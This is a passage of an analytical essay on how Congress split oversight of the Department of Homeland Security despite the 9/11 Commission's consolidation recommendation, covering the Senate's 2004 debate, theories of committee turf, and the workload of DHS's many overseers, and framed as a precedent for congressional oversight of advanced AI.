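# What fragmented homeland security oversight predicts for governing advanced AI

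## What did the 9/11 Commission ask Congress to do?

The 9/11 Commission, formally the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States, published its final report on 22 July 2004. Two of its 41 recommendations asked Congress to reorganise its own committees. One concerned the intelligence agencies. The other asked that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), then eighteen months old, answer to one main committee in the House of Representatives and one in the Senate. Congress left authority over the department spread across dozens of panels.

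The episode has come up again because of artificial intelligence. Advanced AI affects defence, intelligence, commerce, science and consumer protection, which different committees already oversee, and there are proposals for dedicated AI committees in the Congress that opens in January 2027. Homeland security is the obvious precedent because it was also a new subject that cut across committee lines, and outside experts urged Congress to redraw them.

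### How a committee acquires a subject

Congress does its detailed work in committees. A standing committee is permanent and can send bills to the full chamber (the "floor") for a vote. A select committee exists for one purpose, often for a limited time, and usually cannot send bills to the floor. A joint committee has members from both chambers.

A committee's jurisdiction is the set of subjects on which it may receive bills and hold hearings. House Rule X and Senate Rule XXV list these subjects, mostly as broad topics such as "public health" and only occasionally as named agencies. *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House*, a guide from the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, uses roads as an example. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee handles road construction and repair, and the Appropriations Committee decides the annual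 funding. If that funding comes from general taxes instead of the fuel-tax fund, precedent brings in Ways and Means, the tax committee. Car safety is a consumer matter and belongs to Energy and Commerce.

Any congressional committee that holds a subject an agency works on can claim a share of its oversight, so an agency with a dozen missions may have many more overseers than an agency with one.

Precedent matters as much as the written lists. When the House sends a bill to a committee, that committee gains jurisdiction over later bills of the same type, even if the referral was a mistake that nobody corrected. If the bill becomes law, amendments to it normally go to the committee that produced it. A chair who lets a rival take one bill may lose the subject for good, which helps explain why committees fight over bills that look minor.

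Sending a bill to committee is called referral, and the House and Senate do it differently. In the House, the Speaker formally refers bills, but the Parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, makes the daily decisions. Before 1975, a House bill could go to only one committee. Now the Speaker can send it to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it (a multiple referral), and since 1995 has had to name one of them as primary. Each committee receives the whole bill but may change only the parts within its jurisdiction. Once the primary committee has finished, the Speaker usually sets a deadline for the others.

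The Senate nearly always refers a bill to one committee. *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* (Oleszek, 2021) explains that the choice depends on which subject predominates in the text, except that any bill with tax provisions goes to the Finance Committee, however short those provisions are. This rule is awkward for forest fires, which can spread across land overseen by different committees. Federal forests belong to the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, while forests on state, tribal or private land belong to Agriculture, Nutrition and Forestry, and a bill about forest fires has to go to one or the other. The Senate can share a bill between committees, but that ordinarily requires an agreement between them and the consent of every senator.

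### Laws, money and oversight

Most committees are authorising committees, which write the laws that create agencies and set their powers. Appropriations committees decide funding separately. The House Appropriations Committee's *The Appropriations Committee* uses the Navy as an example. The Armed Services Committee might authorise a new Navy programme, and the Appropriations Committee then decides whether to fund it and how much to provide. The appropriators work through twelve subcommittees, one of which now handles homeland security. So even an agency with the simplest oversight arrangement answers to four panels, an authorising committee and an appropriations subcommittee in each chamber.

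Congress uses oversight to find out how its laws are working and whether it needs new ones. Its tools include public hearings, private briefings, letters, reports that agencies must file, audits, the yearly budget review and, in the Senate, votes on the president's nominees. Its strongest tool for getting information is the subpoena. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* explains that only committees and their chairs can issue subpoenas. An ordinary member can ask an agency or a company for documents but cannot compel their release, which is one reason members care so much about which committees they sit on.

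In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz divided oversight into "police patrols" and "fire alarms", terms that the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) still uses. In a police patrol, a committee routinely checks an agency's work, as appropriators do in their annual budget hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress relies on citizens, interest groups and the press to report trouble, and then responds. In 2014, for example, news reports and an inspector general revealed long waits for care at veterans' hospitals, and Congress investigated and passed a law. Much the same methods work on private companies, which matters for advanced AI because companies build it.

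A committee's power to investigate also covers more subjects than its power to handle bills. The Congressional Research Service's *House and Senate Committee Organization and Jurisdiction* (2002), an analysis of the plan for DHS, noted that overlaps between committees were likely to be wider and more frequent in oversight than in legislation. A committee with no prospect of writing the law on a subject may still be able to summon the officials in charge of it.

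### Twenty-two agencies and their committees

Before 2002, more than 40 federal agencies did homeland security work, with money from an estimated 2,000 separate appropriations accounts, according to historians at the Department of Homeland Security. In February 2001, seven months before the attacks, a national security panel called the Hart-Rudman Commission recommended moving the main parts of this work into one agency. A House bill to do so and a Senate bill introduced a month after the attacks both got hearings but no further action.

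President George W. Bush first set up a coordinating office in the White House under Tom Ridge, the governor of Pennsylvania, then proposed a full department on 6 June 2002. The House passed the bill in July by 295 votes to 132, and the Senate passed its version in November by 90 to 9. Bush signed the Homeland Security Act on 25 November. DHS opened on 24 January 2003 with Ridge as its first secretary, and most of the agencies moved in on 1 March.

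*There's just one Department of Homeland Security* (Good Authority, 2021) describes the merger of 22 agencies into the department as the largest reorganisation of the federal government in 55 years. The agencies ranged from the Secret Service to an animal disease laboratory, and each already had congressional committees overseeing it. A 2002 analysis, dated four days after Bush's speech, lists fifteen House committees and fifteen Senate committees with some jurisdiction over homeland security. The researchers called their tables representative, not complete.

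| Agency moving into DHS | Where it came from | House committee with a claim in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Customs Service | Treasury | Ways and Means |
| Immigration and Naturalization Service | Justice | Judiciary |
| Transportation Security Administration | Transportation | Transportation and Infrastructure |
| Plum Island Animal Disease Center | Agriculture | Agriculture |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | Independent agency | Transportation and Infrastructure; Science |

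Moving agencies into DHS did not change which committees oversaw their work. Customs officers still dealt with trade, and the House Ways and Means Committee still had jurisdiction over trade. Mergers within the department could even increase the number of committees with authority over a single office. Customs and Border Protection, a DHS bureau, took in parts of the Agriculture, Justice and Treasury departments, and Good Authority counted seven House committees with authority over some part of it.

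Members knew about the mismatch when they voted. A passage of the Homeland Security Act, now in the U.S. Code as *Review of congressional committee structures* (2019), states the nonbinding "sense of Congress" that each chamber should review its committees in light of the new department.

### The two recommendations

Before the 9/11 Commission, at least four other groups wanted Congress to consolidate its work on terrorism or homeland security, according to the 2002 analysis. One of them, Hart-Rudman, had proposed a select committee. Congress also invited the advice, since the bill that Senators John McCain and Joe Lieberman drafted to create the Commission required it to examine congressional oversight (Center for Public Integrity, 2009).

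In May 2004 Ridge testified to the Commission in New York. Tim Roemer, a commissioner who, like Ridge, had served in the House, asked what would improve the department. Ridge tactfully suggested that Congress might reduce the layers of committees his staff dealt with every day, an arrangement Roemer called "absolutely absurd".

The Commission's recommendations to Congress are in chapter 13 of its report, *How to Do It?*, which proposes a reorganisation of the government's security work. Most of the chapter concerns the executive branch, including proposals for a National Counterterrorism Center to join up intelligence and planning and a National Intelligence Director to oversee the spy agencies. A separate section, *Unity of Effort in the Congress*, makes one recommendation on intelligence and another on homeland security. The two recommendations are different but easy to confuse.

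The Commission called existing intelligence oversight "dysfunctional" and offered Congress a choice. Congress could create a joint committee of both chambers, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters from the 1940s to the 1970s. Or each chamber could have a single intelligence committee with both authorising and appropriating powers. The second option was more radical, and the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) notes that no committee in Congress holds both powers today.

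The Commission also said the new body should be small, with perhaps seven or nine members from each chamber and the majority party never more than one seat ahead. Members should serve without term limits so that they could build expertise. The body should have subpoena power, a nonpartisan staff, and a subcommittee dedicated to oversight, with no budget work. It should include one member each from Armed Services, Judiciary, Foreign Affairs and the defence appropriations subcommittee, so that the committees with the largest related interests would be represented.

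The Commission's proposal for homeland security was simpler. It asked Congress to create "a single, principal point of oversight and review", meaning one permanent standing committee in the House and one in the Senate, each with a nonpartisan staff. It left the choice of committee to congressional leaders. The text leading up to the recommendation allows one authorising committee and one appropriations subcommittee in each chamber, the four-panel arrangement described above. The Commission did not ask Congress to combine authorising and appropriating powers here.

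That text differs slightly from the recommendation itself. Allowing "not more than one" authorising committee would shut the others out, whereas a "principal" point of oversight could leave them with minor shares. A chamber could then claim to have complied while several committees kept jurisdiction over parts of the department.

### The Commission's reasons

The Commission wanted the executive branch to act as one against terrorism, and its main argument was that this unity would break down if the officials in charge had to satisfy overseers with conflicting demands. It warned that the other reforms "will not work if congressional oversight does not change too".

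Intelligence is also hard to oversee because few members of Congress know much about the agencies or their technology, and secrecy keeps the rest from learning. Yet all members need some assurance that someone competent is watching. The Commission therefore asked for a small group of long-serving members, who would have time to master the subject and could not blame anyone else if oversight failed.

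For DHS, the Commission was concerned about accountability. It wanted Congress to be able to ask the secretary whether the department had the resources to provide reasonable security against a major attack, and then hold the secretary to the answer. It thought the Justice and Defense departments were already clearly accountable to Congress in this way. DHS leaders, however, appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees. An expert witness from outside the administration, whom the Commission's report does not name, told the Commission that this was perhaps the "single largest obstacle impeding the department's successful development".

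That quotation has been repeated for years, but it is one person's judgement. The section on Congress traces no particular failure at DHS to divided oversight, which would have been hard to do when the department had existed for only a year and a half. The case rests instead on testimony, a comparison with two much older departments and the commissioners' own experience. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the Commission spent little time on the question, relied on members such as its vice-chair Lee Hamilton, a former congressman, and agreed with little debate.

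Two years earlier, Congress had received a respectable argument for dividing oversight among committees. According to the 2002 analysis, committees that share a subject compete for prominence, which keeps them busy and makes it less likely that all of them will neglect it. The drawback is that comprehensive legislation becomes difficult, perhaps impossible, because no committee can write it alone. The Commission discussed only the drawback.

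The Commission ranked strengthening oversight among the most difficult and important of its recommendations. It wrote that little in Washington is harder to change than committee jurisdiction and privileges, and that a committee seat matters to a member of Congress nearly as much as the map of the member's district. It warned that the change might fail unless the public insisted on it. Thomas Kean, who chaired the Commission, later called the DHS proposal "maybe the toughest recommendation" because Congress does not usually reform itself, according to a task force of the Annenberg Foundation Trust at Sunnylands and the Aspen Institute.

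## What did Congress do instead, and why?

Within six months of the Commission's report, the House and the Senate each had a committee with "homeland security" in its name, but older committees in both chambers kept jurisdiction over large parts of DHS. Senators argued publicly over those parts for several days in October 2004, so their reasons are on the record.

### The House committee

The House acted first, creating a temporary Select Committee on Homeland Security on 7 January 2003, two weeks before DHS opened. Unlike most select committees, it could handle bills. It also had to review the House's rules on homeland security and report by 30 September 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Select Committee on Homeland Security* (2004). Its first members included the chairs of the Judiciary Committee and the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, which stood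 to lose jurisdiction if it recommended a strong successor.

The select committee reported on the last day allowed and recommended a permanent standing committee. Its members argued in *Recommendations of the Select Committee on Homeland Security* that the hijackers had exploited gaps between foreign and domestic intelligence and between poorly coordinated border and transport agencies. James Carafano of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the plan in *Homework* (2004) for offering clear authority over all of DHS's homeland security operations. Those operations exclude some of DHS's work, such as rescuing sailors and collecting customs duties. Carafano also pointed to a clause in the House's main bill on the Commission's proposals that required the Rules Committee to act on the advice of the select committee and of "other Committees of existing jurisdiction". This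 gave the committees that stood to lose jurisdiction a say too.

The House of Representatives established the permanent committee on 4 January 2005, in the resolution that set its rules for the new Congress. Rule X gave the committee overall homeland security policy, the management of DHS, and the department's work on borders and ports, customs, transport security, information sharing, research and preparation for terrorist attacks. Under the same rule, Judiciary kept immigration policy and enforcement away from the border, and Ways and Means kept customs revenue. Transportation and Infrastructure kept the Coast Guard and the management of natural disasters, which is most of the work of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

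These exceptions took away much of the committee's jurisdiction. DHS has seven operational agencies: the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), FEMA, the Secret Service, the Coast Guard, and three that deal with customs, immigration or both. In September 2014 the committee's chair, the Texas Republican Michael McCaul, told a Rules subcommittee that his committee had primary jurisdiction over two of them. In *Statement from Congressman Michael T. McCaul*, McCaul (2014) said that cabinet secretaries had given up power to create the department but that committees had refused to do the same.

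### The Senate reorganisation

The Senate's party leaders gave the job to a working group under the two whips, Mitch McConnell and Harry Reid. John McCain, a member, complained that the group met only a few times before the whips wrote the proposal themselves. On 6 October 2004 the Senate voted 96 to 2 to reorganise the executive branch's intelligence agencies, and that evening it turned to its own committees. The next morning McConnell said that Ridge had telephoned that Monday "pleading for relief" from the 25 Senate committees and subcommittees claiming jurisdiction over his department (Congressional Record, 2004).

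The whips' plan, Senate Resolution 445, chose the Governmental Affairs Committee, which already dealt with how the government organises itself, and renamed it the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, chaired it, and Joe Lieberman was its senior Democrat. The plan gave the committee jurisdiction over DHS except for some of its agencies, and floor amendments then removed more.

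| Part of DHS | Senate committee that kept it | How it stayed there |
|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard | Commerce | Left out of the whips' plan |
| Transportation Security Administration | Commerce | Left out of the whips' plan; McCain's attempt to add it failed, 33 to 63 |
| Customs revenue and trade work | Finance | Revenue left out of the plan; an amendment by Max Baucus and Charles Grassley added commercial work |
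| Immigration work | Judiciary | Amendment by Saxby Chambliss and Edward Kennedy |
| Secret Service | Judiciary | Amendment by Orrin Hatch and Patrick Leahy |

The Judiciary Committee also kept a federal police training centre, and the Banking Committee kept flood insurance (Rundquist and Davis 2004, *S.Res. 445*). Some of these exceptions were defined by agency and others by function. As a result, Customs and Border Protection had three authorising committees in the Senate alone: Finance for trade, Judiciary for immigration, and the new committee for everything else.

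McCain called the plan a "farce" and a "joke". Senators then argued over how much of the department the renamed committee would get. Collins said it would have exclusive jurisdiction over less than 38 per cent of the budget and fewer than 8 per cent of the employees, or 13,000 people out of 175,000. Ted Stevens of Alaska, who was about to become chair of the Commerce Committee, replied that only two items were coming out, worth $11 billion, and that the committee would have about $23 billion of a $38.8 billion total, or 59 per cent. The Congressional Record shows that they disagreed because Stevens's two items match the Coast Guard and TSA, while Collins also subtracted the immigration and customs work. Her method excludes bureaus that the committee shared with others, so it understates what the committee could look into, but it is a fair measure of its exclusive jurisdiction.

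Reid defended the new committee differently, saying it would have sole charge of three of the department's four main directorates. Lieberman then pointed out that those three had about 5,700 staff, while the Secret Service alone had 6,381. He compared the exercise to putting a sign on a cat that said "I am a horse" (Vote Smart, *Intelligence Committee Reorganization*, 2004).

Collins gave her figures before the Senate removed the Secret Service. Subtracting its 6,381 employees from her 13,000 leaves about 6,600, a little under 4 per cent of the department.

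The Senate passed the resolution on 9 October by 79 votes to 6. Collins and Lieberman, who would run the enlarged committee, voted against it, as did McCain. McConnell told the Senate that it had avoided letting the perfect be the enemy of the good, which seems partly fair. The resolution gave the committee jurisdiction over FEMA's emergency work, infrastructure protection, intelligence analysis and the department's research. The committee also kept its authority to study the efficiency of every federal agency, so it could investigate parts of DHS whose laws it could not write. Rundquist and Davis judged the resolution the most significant change to Senate committees since 1977. Before the floor amendments, Kean and Hamilton, the Commission's chair and vice-chair, had called the whips' proposals "useful and modest steps".

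The resolution was easier to pass because it created a standing order instead of formally amending the Senate's rules. A standing order binds the Senate in the same way, but ending debate on one normally takes only 60 votes, while a rules change needs 67. This approach left some uncertainty about the boundaries between the new committee and neighbouring committees. Rundquist and Davis expected those boundaries to emerge in practice, as the Senate referred bills.

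### Appeals since 2007

Leaders of the House committee from both parties repeatedly asked for consolidated jurisdiction. Bennie Thompson, a Mississippi Democrat who chaired the committee from 2007, tried to gain jurisdiction and failed. In January 2012 he and Peter King, the New York Republican who had succeeded him as chair, wrote to the Speaker to ask for consolidation. *Politics Over Security* (Zuckerman 2012) lists others who had asked by then, including a commission on weapons of mass destruction, the Bipartisan Policy Center and President Bush's former homeland security adviser.

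The largest push came in 2014, ten years after the Commission's report. More than 60 security leaders signed a full-page newspaper advertisement in May. Kean and another commissioner, Jamie Gorelick, testified to the House committee in July, and Kean said he had found nobody, inside or outside Congress, who disagreed with the recommendation. But 63 senators had voted against McCain's amendment. By 2014 members seldom defended the arrangement in public, but they did not change it.

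In September 2014 the first three confirmed secretaries of the department, Tom Ridge, Michael Chertoff and Janet Napolitano, sent McCaul a specific plan for the House. The Homeland Security Committee would have primary jurisdiction over DHS and share intelligence matters with the Intelligence Committee. Most other claims to jurisdiction would end, but Judiciary would keep immigration. Transportation and Infrastructure would keep everything it had until a new chair took over, evidently because the secretaries wanted to avoid a fight with the sitting one. The House did not adopt the plan.

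Thompson, by then chair again, returned to the Rules Committee in October 2020 with *Proposed Rule X Changes for Committee on Homeland Security Jurisdiction*. Committee chairs signed memoranda on coordination in 2017 and 2021, but these left the basic division of jurisdiction in place. In 2021 Good Authority described consolidation as the only major Commission recommendation that Congress had not carried out. The House rules for 2025 and 2026 still exclude immigration policy and customs revenue from the Homeland Security Committee's jurisdiction. In the Senate, the 2004 resolution still determines which parts of DHS fall under the homeland security committee's jurisdiction.

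### What the older committees knew

Carafano wrote that committee chairs had blocked reform because they would not give up jurisdiction. The senators who kept jurisdiction over parts of DHS, however, said that each agency did work unrelated to terrorism, that their committees understood this work, and that a committee devoted to security would neglect or damage it.

The Coast Guard is the clearest example. Stevens listed its jobs as search and rescue, fisheries patrols (its main task in Alaska), drug interdiction, oil spills, icebreaking and boat inspection. The same ships do several of these jobs, so a committee that valued them only for port security might buy the wrong ships or send them to the wrong places. Even Trent Lott, who voted with McCain on TSA, thought there was a strong case for leaving the Coast Guard with Commerce.

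Daniel Inouye of Hawaii argued that the Commerce Committee should keep its jurisdiction over TSA. To strengthen cockpit doors after the 2001 attacks, the committee needed to know how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, how planes are built and when airlines service them. To pay for machines that detect explosives, it drew on its authority over airport funding. The decision to let pilots carry guns raised the question of what a bullet would do to a pressurised cabin. Inouye added that the first head of TSA had been a tough law enforcement official who knew little about transport and did not last long. He attributed the department's troubles to its being new and underfunded, and said that rearranging committees would not fix them.

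Grassley's case for keeping customs under the Finance Committee was economic. The government collected more than $23 billion a year in duties and trade fees, and the committee had overseen that work for 188 years. It also handles trade agreements, which set the tariffs that customs officers collect. Grassley gave the Senate an example of security stopping trade, which the Congressional Record prints in full. Thirty-six hours after the September 11 attacks, Daimler-Chrysler announced that it would close an assembly plant because parts could not get through from Canada. Ford left five plants idle for a week. Grassley argued that a committee focused only on keeping terrorists out would never learn the details of customs law and would give too little weight to costs like these.

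Hatch and Leahy based their case for Judiciary Committee oversight of the Secret Service on the criminal code. The agency was founded in 1865 to fight counterfeiting, and it still investigates bank fraud, identity theft and computer crime under laws that the committee writes. Hatch thought the committee responsible for those powers should be able to ask how agents used them. Lieberman replied that the agency also plans security for events such as the Olympics and the party conventions, where the main fear is terrorism. Both descriptions of the agency are accurate, but they don't settle which committee should oversee it.

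The case for the immigration amendment was weaker. Chambliss, who chaired the immigration subcommittee, said that most immigration questions were legal ones and that Judiciary's members were mostly lawyers. But he opened by arguing that Judiciary deserved "parity" because Commerce had kept the Coast Guard and TSA and Finance had kept customs revenue. Once one committee has an exception, the next can ask for one without saying much about the agency involved. Lieberman noticed this too when Leahy asked why the Secret Service should go to the new committee if the Coast Guard had not.

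Robert Byrd, the Senate's leading historian of its own procedure, criticised both the Commission and its proposal to give one intelligence committee authorising and appropriating powers, which the Senate rejected by 23 votes to 74. He quoted a senator from 1883 who wanted "one committee as a check upon another". He said that only four of the ten commissioners had served in Congress, and that they had not interviewed him, Stevens or Inouye, the most senior appropriators in the field. He also found no specific evidence in their report that the existing process was at fault. Byrd was right about the lack of evidence, and the Commission's case on DHS had the same weakness.

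The expertise argument is strong for the Coast Guard's rescue and fisheries work and for customs duties, where the committee would have to learn a large subject that has little to do with terrorism. It is much weaker for TSA, whose whole job is security and which was less than three years old in October 2004, so nobody had long experience of it. Stevens also gave a reason for keeping TSA under Commerce that opponents could have quoted against him. He wanted airport screening to return to private companies, and he said Governmental Affairs would not make this happen because, unlike Commerce, it felt no pressure from the airlines. When a committee has dealt with an industry for decades, its knowledge of the industry is hard to separate from its sensitivity to the industry's wishes.

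Lieberman had a more general answer. He recalled that when Congress was creating DHS, almost every agency it proposed to move objected that the department was too big and that the agency should stay where it was. Congress overruled them all, but later accepted the same argument from its own committees.

### What members stood to lose

A seat on the right committee gives a member of Congress publicity, money for constituents and campaign support. Good Authority points out that a hearing on border security or terrorism can supply a memorable clip for a re-election campaign. The Senate's spending bill for 2005 set aside about $4 billion for the DHS office that handled preparedness grants to states and cities, and a member who helps write the rules for such grants can use them to benefit the places that elect them. Industries also have an obvious reason to donate to members who write their laws.

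*Why Congressional Reforms Fail* (2002), the political scientist E. Scott Adler's study of attempts to reorganise House committees since the 1940s, builds on this to offer a general explanation. Members seek seats on committees that matter to their districts, and over the years they build ties with the agencies and interest groups involved. A reorganisation would destroy that investment, and few voters would reward them for it, because few know or care which committee handles what. Members can therefore support reform in principle and still vote to protect their own committee. On this account, reform plans usually pass, but only after members have removed the parts that would hurt them.

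Much of the Senate debate fits this explanation. Grassley read out letters from retailers, customs brokers and a coalition of 24 large companies that wanted Finance to keep jurisdiction over customs. The business groups had dealt with that committee for years and had heard only rumours of a change. Alaska and Hawaii depend heavily on ships and planes, and all four of their senators voted against moving TSA. But state interests don't fully explain the vote, because Maine's two senators split. Collins, who would have gained TSA for her committee, voted to move it, while Olympia Snowe, who sat on Commerce, voted to leave it there. Lott and McCain also sat on Commerce, but they voted to move TSA.

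Adler's explanation works less well for the Secret Service. Its investigations bring few grants or jobs to any particular state, and no industry lobby appears in the debate on its behalf. Hatch and Leahy may have wanted the prestige, or they may have believed what they said about the criminal code.

In *Turf Wars* (1997), David C. King, another political scientist, asks why committees gain and lose subjects all the time without any change in the written rules. He answers by distinguishing statutory jurisdiction, which is the list in the rules, from common law jurisdiction, which builds up as bills are referred to committees. When a new subject fits no committee's list, an ambitious member can hold hearings on it and draft a bill in words that point to his or her own committee. If the Parliamentarian sends the bill there, later bills on the subject follow. When a chamber eventually rewrites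 its rules, it mostly writes down what the referrals have already settled.

TSA's history fits the pattern King describes in his book. McCain now called it a joke to leave the agency with Commerce, but he had claimed it for Commerce three years earlier. Stevens told the Senate that TSA had ended up there because McCain had written a memorandum to the Parliamentarian saying that it belonged there. McCain conceded that this was probably correct, and added that it was before the 9/11 Commission existed.

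King's account also suggests that a new committee will struggle even when the rules are on its side, because precedent favors its rivals. The House committee's experience is consistent with this. In July 2014 Thompson complained that it was on course to receive the fewest bills since its creation, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Rising Terrorist Threat and the Unfulfilled 9/11 Recommendation* (2015). He told McCaul that being the department's real overseer "comes with a price", which was asserting jurisdiction, and that he had tried to do this himself as chair. The falling count is weak evidence on its own, since Congress was passing few bills of any kind that year. King's argument also has limits here, because the 2005 rules did more than record old referrals. They gave the new committee subjects, such as transport security, on which other committees had strong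 claims.

The two explanations are compatible. Adler's explains why members resist changing the written rules, and King's explains why changing them may achieve less than supporters hope.

### The Bolling plan

The House had a similar fight thirty years earlier, without a terrorist attack to prompt it. In 1973 it set up a Select Committee on Committees, with five members from each party, under Richard Bolling, a Missouri Democrat. The House had not thoroughly reorganised its committees since 1946, and subjects such as energy were scattered among many of them. Bolling's plan would have limited most members to one major committee. It would also have put energy and environmental matters under one committee, split the Education and Labor Committee in two, and taken trade and other non-tax subjects away from Ways and Means.

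Members of the committees that would shrink fought the plan, as did their outside allies. Labour unions, for instance, opposed dividing Education and Labor because they had friends in senior positions there. In May 1974 the House Democrats, who held the majority, voted 111 to 95 to send the plan to a party panel under Julia Butler Hansen of Washington state. The ballot was secret, so no member had to explain the vote at home. Hansen's panel wrote a milder version that left most committees with their main subjects, and on 8 October 1974 the House chose it over Bolling's by 203 votes to 165.

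Some of the changes in Hansen's version spread authority more widely. It introduced multiple referral, which let committees with competing claims to a bill share it instead of fighting over it. Although the resolution began as an attempt to simplify the committee system, it also added a Permanent Select Committee on Aging, which lasted until the House removed it from the rules in 1993.

Bolling's defeat fits Adler's account closely, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Adler used it as one of the cases to develop that account. The DHS reorganisations are a better test. They came after both books, and reformers had advantages that Bolling lacked: a national catastrophe, a popular commission, the victims' families and a president who wanted the change. The outcome was still similar to that of 1974, in that a reform passed after the committees most affected had removed much of what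 would have weakened them.

Party leaders might have forced a stronger version through. Speaker Carl Albert had supported creating Bolling's committee, but in 1974 he did not press his party to accept its plan. Thirty years later, when McCain tried to move oversight of TSA, Senate leaders Bill Frist and Tom Daschle and both parties' whips voted against him.

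## What has divided oversight of homeland security cost?

Supporters of consolidation usually start with the number of congressional panels that oversee DHS. The number is large on any count, but the published figures include different things, and these differences account for most of the apparent rise since 2004.

### Counting the overseers

The 9/11 Commission's figure of 88 covered committees and subcommittees. In *INSIDE WASHINGTON*, Caldwell (2011) of the Associated Press gave a total of 108, but this included caucuses "and the like". Caucuses are only informal groups of members who share an interest. Others, including Federal News Network's *With 108 Congressional bosses, DHS at oversight 'tipping point'*, soon repeated the 108 as if it covered only committees and subcommittees.

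The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that DHS dealt with 92 committees and subcommittees in the Congress of 2011 and 2012, plus 27 caucuses, commissions and groups. Counting only committees and subcommittees, the number had risen from 88 to 92. It has hardly changed since. The Atlantic Council's *Future of DHS Project* (2020), written by a former DHS official and a colleague, put it at "ninety-plus". Good Authority put it at more than 90 in 2021, which appears to be the latest count.

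The usual comparison is with the Defense Department, which has about ten times the budget and answers to 36 committees and subcommittees. That count overstates how divided defence oversight is, because almost all of it takes place in the Armed Services committees and the matching appropriations panels, according to Inserra (2017) in *DHS Swamped With Excessive Oversight Demands*. A department can have dozens of nominal overseers without much trouble if one committee in each chamber clearly leads.

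Most of the 90-odd panels are subcommittees. The Atlantic Council found that eleven full committees in the House and nine in the Senate oversee parts of DHS, and it broke the figures down by agency.

| DHS agency | House committees | Senate committees |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and Border Protection | 7 | 7 |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement | 4 | 5 |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | 5 | 3 |
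| Secret Service | 3 | 3 |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | 3 | 2 |
| Coast Guard | 3 | 2 |
| Citizenship and Immigration Services | 3 | 2 |
| Transportation Security Administration | 2 | 3 |

These totals include the Appropriations Committee, so the House figure for TSA is the minimum possible. Customs and Border Protection is at the other extreme. When a truck brings tomatoes in from Mexico, the House Agriculture Committee has jurisdiction over the inspection of the tomatoes, and Ways and Means over any duty on them. Judiciary covers immigration law as it applies to the driver, Foreign Affairs covers visa policy, and Transportation and Infrastructure covers the building where the truck stops. The Homeland Security Committee covers border security, and Appropriations decides the funding.

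### The workload

DHS officials told Caldwell that in 2009 the department answered 11,680 letters from Congress, gave 2,058 briefings and sent 232 witnesses to 166 hearings. Over about 250 working days, that averages 47 letters and eight briefings a day, and two hearings every three days. Staff spent about 66 work-years answering Congress, at a cost of about $10 million. That is roughly $150,000 per work-year, so the $10 million is probably the cost of the staff's time and not an additional expense.

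Sixty-six work-years is a tiny share of the department's labour. It is about 0.04 per cent of a year's work by the 175,000 employees DHS had in 2004, by Senator Collins's figure, and about 0.025 per cent for the 260,000 it has now, according to Michigan Public's *'Homeland Security' has spawned political insecurity since DHS was born* (2026).

The estimate of 66 work-years may be too low. A 2007 analysis by the department's own legislative affairs office estimated that each hearing took one person a month to prepare, or 14 work-years for 166 hearings. The Atlantic Council thought that preparation took hundreds of hours and follow-up hundreds more. At 500 hours per hearing, the hearings alone would take 40 work-years, leaving little of the 66 for letters and briefings. Even if the true total were ten times higher, it would be well under one per cent of the department's workforce.

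Consolidating committees would not save all of that time either, because members can write to the department whatever committees they sit on.

Comparing DHS with the Department of Veterans Affairs gives a better idea of what divided oversight adds. Veterans Affairs was close to DHS in budget and size but answered mainly to one committee in each chamber. In 2007 and 2008 its officials testified at half as many hearings as DHS officials and gave less than a tenth as many briefings, according to the Annenberg Foundation Trust at Sunnylands and Aspen Institute's *Task Force Report on Streamlining and Consolidating Congressional Oversight* (2013). If DHS had also answered mainly to one committee in each chamber, it might have avoided about 80 hearings a year and most of its briefings. That is probably an upper limit, since Veterans Affairs does nothing as contentious as immigration enforcement.

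The load also varies while the number of overseers stays the same. DHS took part in 289 hearings in 2011 and 2012, or about 145 a year. *Excessive Oversight Harms U.S. Homeland Security* (Tucker and Inserra, 2014) reports 105 hearings and more than 1,650 briefings in the 2013 fiscal year. That is about two hearings a week, down by more than a third from 2009. Some of the drop is due to timing, because that fiscal year began in October 2012 and included an election and the start of a new Congress, when committees hold few hearings. The numbers are also rough. The Atlantic Council wrote that DHS officials testified about once a week under President Obama, which is about half the lowest of these annual figures.

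### The time of senior officials

Even a small total burden can be a problem if it falls on the few people who run the department. The Atlantic Council reported that under Obama the secretary of homeland security testified at more than ten hearings a year, while the secretary of defense testified at three or four. The first number comes from informal records in the department's legislative affairs office, and the second from the memory of former officials.

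If each hearing took a secretary two days, including rehearsal, ten would take 20 days, or about 8 per cent of a working year. At the defense secretary's rate, hearings would take about a week. Divided oversight would therefore take a little over two weeks of the secretary's year, a real loss but a smaller one than the complaints suggest. Janet Napolitano, then secretary, wrote in 2010 that officials and their staff were often "spending more time responding to congressional requests and requirements" than doing their security work. That could be true of the staff who prepare hearings, but it cannot be true of the department as a whole.

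Other senior officials felt the burden less. Federal News Network interviewed several in 2011, including Rafael Borras, the under secretary for management, who said the effect on his office had been minimal in his first nine months. Elaine Duke, who had held the same job, testified about eight times a year, far less often than her office had in the department's early days. She regularly talked to members and their staff before they called a hearing, and she thought the time well spent. The management office is one of the less contentious parts of DHS, so these two may have had it easier than the head of TSA or of Customs and Border Protection. Still, their experience suggests that some of the early strain came from the department being new.

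An agency can also refuse to testify. In November 2012 John Pistole, who ran TSA, turned down an invitation from the House aviation subcommittee, saying it had no jurisdiction over TSA. Bill Shuster, the Pennsylvania Republican about to take over as chair, conceded that the panel had no "direct jurisdiction" but said that an agency that held up travellers should answer to it. The inspector general of DHS, who audits the department from inside, still agreed to testify at the hearing.

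### Many instructions, little direction

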